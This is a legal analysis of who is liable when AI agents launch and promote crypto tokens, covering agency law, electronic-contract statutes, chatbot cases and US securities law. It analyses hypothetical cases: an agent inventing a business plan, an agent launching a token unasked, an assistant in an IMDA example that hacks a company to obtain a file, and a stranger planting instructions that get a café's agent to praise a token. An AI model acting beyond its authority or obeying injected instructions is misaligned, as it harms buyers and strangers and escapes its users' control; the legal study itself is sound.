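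An owner who gave no such signal can still be liable by estoppel if they carelessly caused the buyers' mistaken belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. An owner who reads the posts on Monday and says nothing until Friday could therefore be liable to everyone who relied on them in between. Staying anonymous does not protect the owner either, because a hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave the legal agent less authority than outsiders would have assumed.

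Under the doctrine of ratification, the law treats a principal who approves an act afterwards as having authorized it from the start. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a consumer sued three lenders and two marketing companies over an unlawful text-message advertisement that another firm had sent. Four of the five had not ratified it, because the sender was not their legal agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the sender, but it had not ratified the advertisement either, because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A café owner who reads the posts and keeps collecting fees is in a worse position than that company. But the fees come from trading in a token that the owner did ask for, so keeping them does not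 clearly amount to approving the promise.

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, whether or not the employee had authority, and sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the act. The rule applies when the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the legal agent does the work. It would cover a social media manager on the café's payroll, but usually not a freelancer. Inventing a business plan while promoting the café's token would probably be within the scope of the manager's job, because the manager was trying to serve the café.

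### Software cannot be a legal agent

These rules assume that the helper is a person. A comment in the Restatement excludes computer programs from being principals or legal agents and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the apparent consensus but points out two weaknesses. The comment describes the position only "at present", and it cites a single article and omits earlier scholars who disagreed.

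The exclusion has reasons beyond habit. A legal agent has to consent to the principal's control, and actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes. It is hard to know what either test would mean for a language model. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether agency law should apply to software, and Kolt quotes both sides. Fischer wrote in 1997 that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Bellia replied in 2001 that the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as one between principal and agent. Chopra and White proposed a sliding scale, with a stronger case for applying agency law the more autonomous the software is.

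*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) rejects applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treats it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when people build and manage them. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have worked hard to make software do what its user wants and no more, but have given too little attention to loyalty and to outsiders who deal with the software. The café token's buyers are such outsiders.

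### Two routes to the café's invented promise

A court that follows the Restatement will treat the AI agent as a tool. For example, someone who uses software to schedule a post has made that post, and whether the software had authority is irrelevant.

A court could instead apply the agency rules as if the AI agent were a legal agent. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a command or a permission setting would then be evidence of express authority, and that authority might be implied if the user had repeatedly let the software do the same kind of task without stepping in. A defendant could argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. These are the two usual defenses that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies, and neither works if the AI agent is a tool.

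Here is whose statement the promise would probably be under each approach.

| How the promise reached buyers | The AI agent is a tool | The AI agent is like a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wrote it and the AI agent posted it | The owner's | The owner's, by actual authority |
| The AI agent invented it and posted it from the café's account | The owner's, and perhaps the operator's | The owner's, by apparent authority |
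| The AI agent invented it and posted it from a launch bot's account | That of whoever was using the bot: the owner, the operator or both | Probably the operator's; not the owner's unless the owner ratified it |
| The AI agent launched the token unasked and promoted it | The operator's | The operator's, if launching and promoting tokens was what the operator set it up to do |

Whether a launch bot is treated as its owner's tool or as something like a legal agent matters most to the owner when the bot invents a promise and posts it from its own account. If the bot is a tool, the promise is the owner's, because the owner used the bot that produced it. If the bot is like a legal agent, the owner authorized only the launch, and the promise falls outside both actual and apparent authority.

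Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law fails where it is needed most. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and the hardest AI cases are those in which the software exceeds its user's directions. This is a good objection to relying on authority, but a weaker one to relying on employer liability, which also covers unauthorized acts. An operator can rewrite its software's instructions or switch it off, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. But a court would have to treat software as an employee to apply the employer rule, and the Restatement does not allow that.

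Treating the AI agent as a tool makes its acts the user's acts, without any need to show that the agent had authority. It doesn't attribute knowledge to the user, so it may be enough for strict liability but not for fraud. The result can also be harsh, since a person who asks an agent for a token has little reason to expect it to write a business plan too. American courts will probably still prefer this approach, because it follows the Restatement and stops defendants from blaming the software.

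### Contracts made by software

Contract law dealt with machines long before language models existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case discussed in Solicitors Journal, the court accepted that a driver and a car park could make a contract through an automatic machine. American law now has similar rules for software. Forty-nine states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, and New York has its own statute. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review. An electronic agent can make a binding contract with a person or with another electronic agent, and two agents can do so even if no person knew what they had agreed. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make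 it.

Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. UETA's official comments describe it as a tool and state that the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters expected that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

If the café's AI agent promised a trading firm $5,000 to keep a market going in the token, the lack of human review would not by itself make the contract invalid. But E-SIGN protects the contract only if the AI agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which the owner would dispute. Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any manner. Neither statute settles whether an AI agent with both a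 user and an operator is the electronic agent of one or both.

The two statutes also don't determine regulatory fault. UETA keeps other substantive law in force, and E-SIGN overrides little more than requirements for paper and handwritten signatures. A sale can therefore be a properly formed contract and still be an illegal securities offering. The statutes don't establish who made a misleading statement about a token, or what that person had to know to be liable.

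### An airline's chatbot and a recruiter's software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price and claimed the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

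In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind courts.

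Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they choose to deploy. That seems right when a business puts a chatbot on its own website to explain its policies. If the café's AI agent posted from the café's account, buyers could make a similar argument against the café. The Air Canada case helps buyers less against an owner who tagged somebody else's launch bot, because Air Canada had deployed the chatbot itself.

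*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, addresses whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable as an employer's agent. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform, that every employer had rejected him, and that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The discrimination statutes cover employers and their "agents". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could plausibly be such an agent, because employers had delegated to it their traditional task of advancing or rejecting candidates. She dismissed the separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

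The claim was that Workday itself was the employers' agent, although Frankfurt Kurnit describes the ruling as treating Workday's AI tools as the agent. The difference matters because a company is a legal person and can be a legal agent. In footnote 83, the SEC counts an issuer's "agents" as part of the issuer. If the café owner is the issuer, buyers could argue that the operator was the owner's legal agent and the bot was the operator's tool, without having to claim that software can be an agent.

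Lin also distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. Picking a name and a ticker out of a post, as Clanker's model does, looks like rote work, while making up a plan for three shops looks more like taking part in a decision. But Lin was interpreting discrimination statutes on a motion to dismiss, so her decision is only an analogy for securities law.

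### What if no human did anything wrong?

Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* raises the more basic objection that if an AI agent acts on its own, there may be no human wrongdoer whose liability can pass to anyone else. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. Without a human wrongdoer, the doctrines of agency and vicarious liability, in the paper's words, "hit a dead end".

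In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which the Ministry of Justice backs, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. This non-binding statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because AI is not a legal person. An employer can, however, be liable for an employee who misuses AI. The UKJT believes that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI, because a claimant often does not need vicarious liability. Whittaker, who was a member of the UKJT's expert group, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement does not cover the formation of contracts by AI.

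One alternative is to sue people for their own carelessness. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT would look for the careless decision in design, testing or deployment that allowed a false output. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is liable for harm caused by an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An operator that lets a language model promote tokens could hardly argue that an invented business plan was unforeseeable. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, however, the UKJT accepts that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the law.

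A second reply, which the UKJT added after consultation, concerns duties that a person cannot delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital owing such a duty to its patients is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it used the tool carefully. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that the hospital could then try to recover some of the money from the tool's developer. These duties are rare, and token buyers are unlikely to be owed one. In the United States, though, the duty to register a security has a similar effect, because a person whom the law treats as the seller cannot escape it by having software make the sale.

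A business may also be responsible for a chatbot it presents as speaking on its behalf. The UKJT thinks a court would probably treat the chatbot on a business's website this way, but Enyo Law notes that no English case has decided whether AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. Someone who only passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A café owner who reposted the bot's announcement would want to rely on this, but the label would need to be obvious.

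Under another section of the Restatement, American agency law can hold a principal liable for an act they authorized or ratified if it would have been wrongful had they done it themselves, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Principals may therefore be liable in more cases than Clifford Chance suggests. Nobody authorized the invented promise, so the rule would cover it only if the owner ratified it. The rule also still assumes that the agent is a person.

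Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm", Frankfurt Kurnit reports. The buyers would still have to prove their case.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened a working group of more than 20 members of the legal community and published their discussions as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The group considered agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence, and it came to no firm view on who should pay when everyone has been careful. The paper covers only private law, but it assumes that technology-neutral statutes still apply to people who act through AI.

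The group thought the law can "look through" an AI agent to the person who instructed it when the agent follows its instructions. This is much harder when the agent departs from them. In the group's example, Alice asks an assistant run by Company Y to book a popular class. She has told it to check with her before doing anything drastic, but she is asleep when booking opens, and the file with her details is offline. The assistant hacks the company that stores the file, and strangers' data leaks.

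Some members thought that unpredictable behaviour is itself foreseeable by now, so anyone who deploys an AI agent accepts the risk. Others doubted that this was specific enough, because the legal test is generally whether a person could have foreseen the type of harm. That test helps the café token's buyers, because it would be enough if false claims and trading losses were foreseeable, even if three imaginary shops were not. But if the type of harm was unforeseeable and no stricter rule applies, the victims may bear the loss, and the group left open whether they should.

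### Who is the principal, and can there be two?

The café owner told the AI agent what to launch, but the operator runs the agent. The Restatement allows two people to appoint the same legal agent as coprincipals. It also allows a chain, in which a legal agent authorized to do so appoints a subagent. By analogy, naaate's request fits the chain, because naaate told Aether to use Clanker. Nobody had authorized Aether to launch PARADOX.

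A similar question arises when one employer lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver. The hirer told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and the driver negligently injured someone. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was the responsible employer, even though the hire contract said the driver would be the hirer's employee. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal later accepted that two employers can share vicarious liability. It held two firms liable for a worker who had flooded a factory, because both were entitled to control the work.

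IMDA's group also considered whether Alice should count as a deployer, because she set the goals and limits, but most members preferred to call her a user. Company Y's terms made her responsible for everything the assistant did. Such terms can divide the loss between a user and an operator, but they generally cannot bind people who never agreed to them, just as the hire contract did not determine who was liable to the man the crane injured.

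If the operator is the user's legal agent, as the comparison with *Mobley* suggests, it owes the user a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in the user's best interests. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* calls this duty one of the highest standards the law imposes. The café's operator would need to be open with the owner about its half of the trading fees. Operators will therefore prefer to say that they only provide a service. For a one-line launch they may be right, because the user may have no more control over the operator than a passenger who names a destination has over the taxi company. The argument is weaker if the AI agent manages a user's wallet for months and takes instructions throughout.

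For the café token, the crane case suggests looking first to the operator for responsibility. The owner decided what to launch, but the operator controlled how the AI agent behaved, including whether it could post unapproved business plans. If the AI agent posted from the café's account, the owner also gave buyers a reason to trust those posts, and a court could hold both the owner and the operator responsible for the promise.

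## Is the user who wrote the prompt liable?

Even if a court attributes the promise about the three shops to the café owner, that alone does not make the owner liable to the buyers. A promise can turn the sale of a token into the sale of a security, but liability falls on sellers, and the owner will deny having sold anything.

The buyers would start with Section 5 of the Securities Act (*Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*), which makes it unlawful for "any person, directly or indirectly" to sell a security by any means of interstate communication unless a registration statement is in effect. The company must file this statement with the SEC, describing its business, finances and risks. Section 5 also prohibits most offers before that filing. Liability is strict, and using software does not avoid it. In *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, Klungness and Rosenthal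 warn that using software to raise money from American investors under an investment contract is probably a securities offering.

The Act exempts transactions from Section 5 unless they are by an issuer, an underwriter (roughly, someone who helps to distribute an issuer's securities) or a dealer. Without this exemption, Section 5 would apply to anyone who resells a share. In *Gilligan, Will & Co. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a 1959 case, a federal appeals court called the prohibition and this exemption the crucial provisions. The exemption would cover the café owner's transactions only if the owner is none of the three.

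### Can one sentence make someone an issuer?

The Act defines an issuer as every person who issues or proposes to issue a security. The definition is nearly circular, and Congress wrote it with companies in mind. On the SEC's view, the security is usually the investment contract and not the token, so its issuer ought to be whoever makes the promise, even though someone who types "launch a token" has, in ordinary English, proposed that a token be issued.

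An owner who supplied only a name, a ticker and a picture has created a token but has not issued a security, unless the AI agent's promise counts as the owner's. If the prompt also mentioned opening shops and buying tokens back, the owner could be the issuer of a security.

The SEC separately defines "promoter" in a rule about registration documents. A promoter is someone who takes the initiative in founding and organizing an issuer's business. The term also covers someone who receives at least 10 percent of a class of the issuer's securities, or of the proceeds from selling them, in return for services or property when the business is founded. The café owner's $10,000 is 2.5 percent of what the buyers paid, and it came from trading fees. Under Bankr's default settings, a creator gets 15 percent of the supply, which would meet the 10 percent test if the tokens count as securities and the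 creator's part in the launch counts as a service.

The business the café owner founded is harder to identify, because the café already existed and the three shops never existed. This may not matter much for a refund claim, because the provision under which buyers sue bases liability only on who offered or sold the security and does not mention issuers or promoters.

### Two kinds of seller

That provision is Section 12(a)(1), in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*. It makes anyone who offers or sells a security in violation of Section 5 liable to whoever bought it "from him". The leading case on those two words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988).

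Billy Pinter, an oil and gas producer, sold unregistered interests in drilling leases. Maurice Dahl, a California real estate broker, invested about $310,000 and told friends, relatives and business associates about the venture, and they each invested about $7,500. Dahl helped them with the forms and took no commission. When the leases proved worthless, Dahl and the others sued Pinter, who argued that Dahl was also a seller and should share the liability.

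The Court held that a buyer can sue the owner who passed title to the security, or a person who successfully solicited the purchase at least partly for their own financial benefit or the owner's. A person who recommends an investment purely to help the buyer is not a seller. The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had not established whether Dahl hoped to gain anything.

Several appeals courts had used a wider test, which covered anyone whose participation was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the sale. The Court rejected it, partly because it might make accountants and lawyers liable for doing their ordinary work. The rejection helps the café owner a great deal, because causing a token to exist is not the same as selling it, even though nobody could have bought the token without the owner's prompt.

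The owner probably did not pass title to the buyers, because the launch code created the tokens and put them straight into the pool, so the owner never had them. The buyers could reply that the pool was selling for the owner, who had asked for the launch and took a share of every trade, and that otherwise the launch had hundreds of buyers and no seller. That complaint is fair, but the legal argument is weak if the launch worked as Clanker's did, because the owner could not withdraw the tokens or the money that buyers paid for them. The argument would also help only some of the buyers. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that a buyer can't sue the seller's seller, so anyone who received tokens that an earlier buyer had sold back to the pool could not claim that the owner passed title to them. Since all the tokens in a pool are interchangeable, it may be impossible to show who received which.

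Solicitation is the greater legal risk for the user. The owner had the financial motive, because their share of the fees grew with every trade. But the request to the bot was an instruction to software, and although strangers could read it, it did not try to persuade them to buy.

That changes if the owner shares the token with the café's followers and tells them to get in early. In 2022, two federal appeals courts held that social media posts or online videos aimed at a mass audience can be solicitation, the National Law Review reports. One of the cases concerned BitConnect, the scheme with the supposed trading bot. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, which concerned a staking service's token, a federal trial court in California let someone who had bought the token on an exchange sue under Section 12(a)(1), because the provision is not limited to public offerings. An owner who solicits may therefore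 be liable to late buyers as well as early ones.

The people who typed the requests in the best-known launches seem less likely to be liable than the café owner, because DRB's creator fees went to Grok's wallet and LUM's went to Aether. To be liable, a user with no share of the fees would have to urge people to buy the token and have some other financial reason for doing so, such as owning it.

### The buyers' refund

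Suppose a court finds that the café token was sold as a security and that the owner solicited every purchase. Buyers who still hold their tokens can return them and recover the price with interest, less any income they received. If all of them do, the owner owes $400,000, which is 40 times what the owner earned. A year's interest at a plausible rate of 5 percent would add $20,000.

In exchange the owner gets tokens worth $40,000 at the quoted price. The U.S. Supreme Court saw nothing odd in making a person who solicited a sale take over securities they had never owned. But the owner could not sell them for $40,000. Suppose the pool began by valuing the whole supply at $30,000, and these buyers hold every token outside it. If *w* is the buyers' money still in the pool, the tokens' quoted value is:

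*w* × (1 + *w* / 30,000) = 40,000

This gives a *w* of about $22,700, the most the owner could get by selling every returned token. After counting the $10,000 in fees, the owner is still about $367,000 short, before interest.

A buyer who has already sold can claim damages instead. Someone who paid $1,000 and sold for $100 would recover $900 plus interest.

The owner cannot reduce these sums by showing that the whole crypto market fell. The U.S. Code allows that defence against claims over false statements under Section 12(a)(2), but not against claims over missing registration. A waiver in the launch service's terms would not help either, because the Act voids any term that makes a buyer waive its protection.

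The buyers' knowledge that the token was unregistered is also no defence. A buyer can therefore wait for most of a year, keep the tokens if the price rises and demand a refund if it falls. The U.S. Supreme Court admitted that this may seem unfair but accepted it as an incentive for sellers to register.

However, a buyer who was mainly a promoter can lose the claim under the defence of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"). The defence applies only if the buyer is at least as responsible as the defendant for the illegal sale. Courts look at how much the buyer invested compared with the people they recruited, what the buyer received for recruiting them, and whether the buyer helped to plan the offering. Many token buyers recruit other buyers, but few help to plan the launch.

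Buyers must also sue within one year of the violation, and no more than three years after the security was first offered to the public. If the person who made the request used a pseudonym, the year may run out before anyone learns their name. If the owner does pay, it is unclear whether the operator must contribute, because Section 12 has no provision on contribution between sellers and the Court left the question open.

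### What if the owner wrote the promise, or never saw it?

If the owner wrote the promise and the AI agent only posted it, the buyers' case is much stronger. Using the agent to publish that promise, to attract buyers and earn a share of the fees, looks like solicitation by the owner. The owner would have to argue that the token was not a security.

Suppose instead that the AI agent invented the promise on Monday, and the owner found it on Wednesday and shared it as good news. Anyone who bought after seeing the owner's post has nearly as good a claim as if the owner had written the promise. Those who bought on Monday or Tuesday have a harder case, because they would have to argue that the owner ratified the agent's earlier posts and persuade a court to apply the doctrine of ratification to software.

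Liability is least certain for an owner who never knew about the promise. Ignorance is no defence to a claim under Section 12(a)(1), but an owner who did not know about the posts may not have solicited anyone. If the court treats the AI agent as a tool, its posts are the owner's posts, and the owner could owe $400,000 for posts they never read. A judge who disliked that result could point to the test in *Pinter*, which depends on why a person solicited the purchase, because an owner can hardly have had a motive for a post they did not know about. The buyers would answer that the owner wanted fees from the beginning and that the post helped to produce them. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

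Under Section 12(a)(2), by contrast, a seller is not liable for a false statement if they prove that they did not know it was false and could not have found out with reasonable care. This defence might work for an owner who had no warning that the bot wrote business plans, but probably not for one who had seen it invent plans for other people's tokens.

A user who never asked for a launch has neither offered nor sold anything. A post by ting started the conversation that led to PARADOX, but it contained no request for a token or for anyone to buy one. The answer could be different for a person who gave an AI agent a wallet and told it to make money however it could. That person's role is closer to an operator's because they chose to let the agent look for something to launch, even though they did not choose the launch itself.

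### What happened when buyers sued a token's creator

The owner's best defence is that the café token is not a security, and a recent case strengthens that defence. In May 2024 the television personality Caitlyn Jenner launched a token called JENNER on one blockchain and, three days later, another on Ethereum. Jenner promoted both heavily and received 3 percent of every trade in the Ethereum token. Both tokens became worthless. The lead plaintiff, Lee Greenfield, had lost more than $40,000.

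In *Azad v. Jenner* (2026), Judge Stanley Blumenfeld of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claim over the unregistered sale because he found no common enterprise. Holders gained or lost together when the price moved, but he did not think this was enough, because nobody had pooled their money to build anything. The buyers' fortunes were not tied to Jenner's either, because the 3 percent came in whether they made or lost money.

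In the same way, the café owner's fees provide the financial motive that can make the owner a seller, but they are also evidence that the owner's fortunes were separate from the buyers'. The SEC and CFTC similarly say that paying a creator a royalty on every resale does not turn a digital collectible into a security.

The café's buyers could argue that their case differs from the one against Jenner. Jenner had described the token as entertainment, and the talk of buybacks was vague, while the café posts promised a real business whose revenue would support the price. But the plan did not use the buyers' money to open the shops, and Blumenfeld relied on the absence of that kind of pooling. A judge who followed him would probably dismiss the café claim, though another could give more weight to the promised business.

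Blumenfeld did not decide whether Jenner's manager, who had also promoted the token, was a seller. The Block's *Judge says Caitlyn Jenner's JENNER memecoin is not a security* (2026) reports that the state-law claims, including one to recover Jenner's trading fees, can go to a state court. For the café, a similar claim would be worth $10,000 instead of $400,000 but would not depend on whether the token was a security.

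Buyers outside the United States may have no federal claim. According to Winston & Strawn, the law firm that defended Jenner, the court held in an earlier ruling that American securities law does not apply to foreign transactions and that California's securities statutes require the buyer to have dealt directly with the defendant. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for people who bought from a pool.

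### Could an exemption apply?

If the café token was a security, the owner could still seek an exemption from registration, but most exemptions were designed for people who planned an offering. The private-offering exemption is for sales that do not involve the public. Under the version that Pinter tried to use, the seller could not advertise generally, could have no more than 35 purchasers, and had to believe that the purchasers could judge the investment or bear the risk. Pinter failed to prove that the leases qualified. A pool that sells to any wallet could not qualify. Other exemptions permit advertising but require the seller to make filings or check buyers, and the café owner did neither.

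That leaves the exemption for people who are not issuers, underwriters or dealers. It suits an owner who made no promise, but is less safe if someone else, such as the operator, is the issuer. In 1941 a federal appeals court held that a New York association had broken Section 5 by urging people to buy Chinese government bonds and forwarding their money. The association was a volunteer and received no pay, but the court treated it as an underwriter. A café owner who campaigned for a token the operator issued could face the same argument.

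### When a stranger manipulates the agent

The person who prompts a launch is sometimes not the person the AI agent is supposed to obey. Agents read public posts, web pages and messages, where a stranger can hide instructions. For example, a stranger could plan to buy a token early and sell it to later buyers, then get the café's agent to launch the token and praise it from the café's account.

The stranger is then the user, and fits the test in *Pinter* well, having solicited purchases for personal gain. This is probably also fraud. The café owner has done much less. To sue the owner under Section 12(a)(1), the buyers would need to attribute the posts to the owner, who would compare them to posts by someone who had stolen the café's password. That comparison is good if the owner took sensible precautions, but less convincing if the owner connected the account to an agent that acted on anything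 it read. Even then, such carelessness is better evidence of negligence than of a sale.

As with the invented promise, an owner who finds the posts, keeps quiet and collects the fees is in a weaker position.

### Why has nobody sued an ordinary creator?

The SEC does not have to show that anyone bought "from" the owner. In *Pinter*, the SEC argued that it could enforce the registration rules against people whom buyers could not sue under Section 12, and courts in SEC cases have kept using versions of the substantial-factor test. One version requires that the sale would not have happened without the defendant and the defendant's role was more than trivial. A user who ordered the launch easily meets the first requirement and may well meet the second.

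So the owner is legally more exposed to the SEC than to the buyers, but not in practice, because the agency would probably treat the café token as a collectible.

No reported case appears to involve the SEC or a buyer suing an ordinary person simply for creating a token on a launch service. The Jenner case involved a celebrity who campaigned for the token. Buyers who lost money on tokens from pump.fun, a large launch service, sued the company behind it, probably because an operator is usually easier to find and more likely to be able to pay than a token's creator. A person who earned $10,000 from a launch is unlikely to be able to refund $400,000.

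## Is the company that runs the agent liable?

A plaintiff has more reason to sue the operator than the café owner. Each made $10,000 from the café token, but a launch service earns such fees on thousands of tokens and is more likely to be able to pay damages. The operator's software also wrote the posts about the three shops, and the operator could have stopped it from posting at all.

Buyers can sue the operator as a seller. The SEC can also pursue it for taking part in an unregistered sale or helping someone else make one, and either the SEC or the CFTC can accuse it of running a market without a licence. Unless the AI agent has created a derivative, these claims generally require that someone sold the token as a security, and the café case is weak on that point.

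### Is the operator a seller?

Under *Pinter*, buyers can sue a person who passed title to them or who solicited their purchase for financial gain. A trading company does not pass title in every trade. In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed much of a suit in which customers accused Coinbase of illegally selling securities (Stempel, 2026, *Coinbase beats much of customer lawsuit over US token sales*). According to Law360's *Coinbase Largely Beats Crypto Buyers' Securities Suit*, the judge held that Coinbase was not a "statutory seller" in the vast majority of trades on its platform. The suit continues over a smaller number of orders that Coinbase filled from its own stock of tokens.

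If the café launch worked as Clanker's did, the operator never owned the tokens, so it did not pass title to them. An operator that keeps part of each new supply and sells it would be in the same position as Coinbase selling tokens it owns.

Solicitation is the greater risk for the operator. The café owner can say that a request to a bot was not an attempt to persuade anyone to buy, but the operator's bot posted messages urging people to buy. The operator could reply that no employee knew about the posts. However, it had decided to let a language model promote tokens, and it had a financial reason to do so because it earned more with every trade. If any party solicited the purchases in the main version of the café case, it was probably the operator.

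The SEC can instead rely on the substantial-factor test. Many courts use the version from *SEC v. Murphy*, a 1980 appeals court decision, under which a person violates Section 5 if they are both a necessary participant and a substantial factor in an unregistered sale. Being necessary is not enough, because that standard would make a printer liable for producing an essential document.

Every launch bot is a necessary participant in the launches it performs, but not every bot is a substantial factor in them. The nearest comparison in ordinary finance may be a transfer agent, which keeps a company's list of shareholders and issues its stock certificates. In a 2013 case about CMKM Diamonds, a federal appeals court held that a trial was needed to decide whether a transfer agent's part in a large unregistered distribution was substantial, even though the agent had handled the shares. An operator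 whose bot only copies a name and a ticker into fixed code can similarly argue that its part was not substantial. That argument is harder for the café's operator, because its bot also supplied the reason to buy.

### Liability for someone else's violation

Section 15 of the Securities Act makes a person who controls a seller liable along with that seller. The operator controls the AI agent, but the buyers can't rely on that control because the section requires control over another liable person, and software is not a person. The operator also doesn't control the café owner, who is its customer.

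The section is more useful against the people who control the operator. If the operator is a liable seller, founders who control it can owe the buyers the same refund, unless they did not know the relevant facts and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed. This matters when the company has no money or is abroad. Crypto Valley Journal's *Pump.fun and Solana* reports that buyers made such a claim against the founders of pump.fun.

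Aiding and abetting claims are mostly for the government to bring. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors cannot sue for aiding securities fraud. The SEC can, if it proves that the defendant knowingly or recklessly gave substantial assistance to another person's violation. An operator that launches thousands of tokens a day and looks at none of them can say that it knew nothing about the café. This defence gives operators a reason not to check their tokens, but it weakens if somebody complains about a particular token and the operator leaves the bot running.

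In its own administrative proceedings, the SEC can also act against a person who was "a cause" of a violation. If the underlying rule does not require intent, carelessness can be enough, because the SEC only has to show that the person should have known their conduct would contribute to the violation.

Control, aiding and causing all depend on a violation by someone else. If the café owner did nothing illegal by supplying a name, a ticker and a picture, there was no violation for the operator to assist. The operator could then be liable only for its own conduct.

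### Running a market without a licence

A company can also break the law by operating as a broker or exchange without registering with the SEC or qualifying for an exemption, regardless of who created the instruments. A broker is in the business of carrying out securities transactions for other people. An exchange brings together orders from many buyers and sellers, and uses fixed rules under which those orders interact and the parties agree on terms.

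The SEC first applied the exchange rules to a token platform in its case against Zachary Coburn, who founded EtherDelta. It argued that Coburn had caused EtherDelta to operate as an unregistered exchange. The platform combined a website, a list of orders and a smart contract that checked and executed trades. According to the SEC, users placed more than 3.6 million orders in about 18 months, and some of the tokens were securities. Goodwin (2018) adds that 92 percent of the trades came after the SEC had warned in July 2017 that such platforms might have to register. Proskauer's *Registration Requirements for Decentralized Exchanges Under the Federal Securities Laws* recounts that the website displayed the top 500 orders and that the SEC quoted Coburn's remark on Reddit that EtherDelta "functions just like a normal exchange".

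The CFTC brought similar cases against companies that offered derivatives or leveraged tokens, which gain or lose a multiple of another token's change in value. All five defendants settled.

| Defendant | What it ran | What the agency alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zachary Coburn (SEC, 2018) | EtherDelta, a token-trading platform | Causing an unregistered securities exchange | $388,000, including a $75,000 penalty |
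| Opyn (CFTC, 2023) | A website and protocol for a token tied to the square of ether's price | Unregistered swap trading, unregistered handling of customer orders, no customer identity checks, illegal leveraged sales to the public | $250,000 |
| Deridex (CFTC, 2023) | A website and protocol for perpetual contracts | The same as Opyn | $100,000 |
| ZeroEx (CFTC, 2023) | A protocol and a trading website, Matcha | Illegal leveraged sales to the public | $200,000 |
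| Uniswap Labs (CFTC, 2024) | A web interface to the Uniswap protocol | Illegal leveraged sales to the public | $175,000 |

The ZeroEx case makes it harder for an operator to blame its users. An unrelated company had created the tokens, which gave traders roughly twice the gains and losses of ether or bitcoin, but the CFTC (2023) held ZeroEx responsible for letting the public trade them. The CFTC (2024) also brought a case against Uniswap Labs over what it called "a limited number" of leveraged tokens among hundreds of pools. Lowenstein Sandler's *DeFi Takes Another Hit* points out that the CFTC's order relied on the company accepting orders from the public through its own interface. A company whose AI agent takes orders by chat is also accepting them through an interface.

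Opyn is closer to an AI agent that writes derivatives itself. Its token depended on an index that Opyn had created, which quadrupled if the price of ether doubled. Opyn blocked American internet addresses, but the CFTC considered this insufficient because Americans could still get in. A location check like the one Bankr makes before launching a pool with tokenized shares may therefore not be enough.

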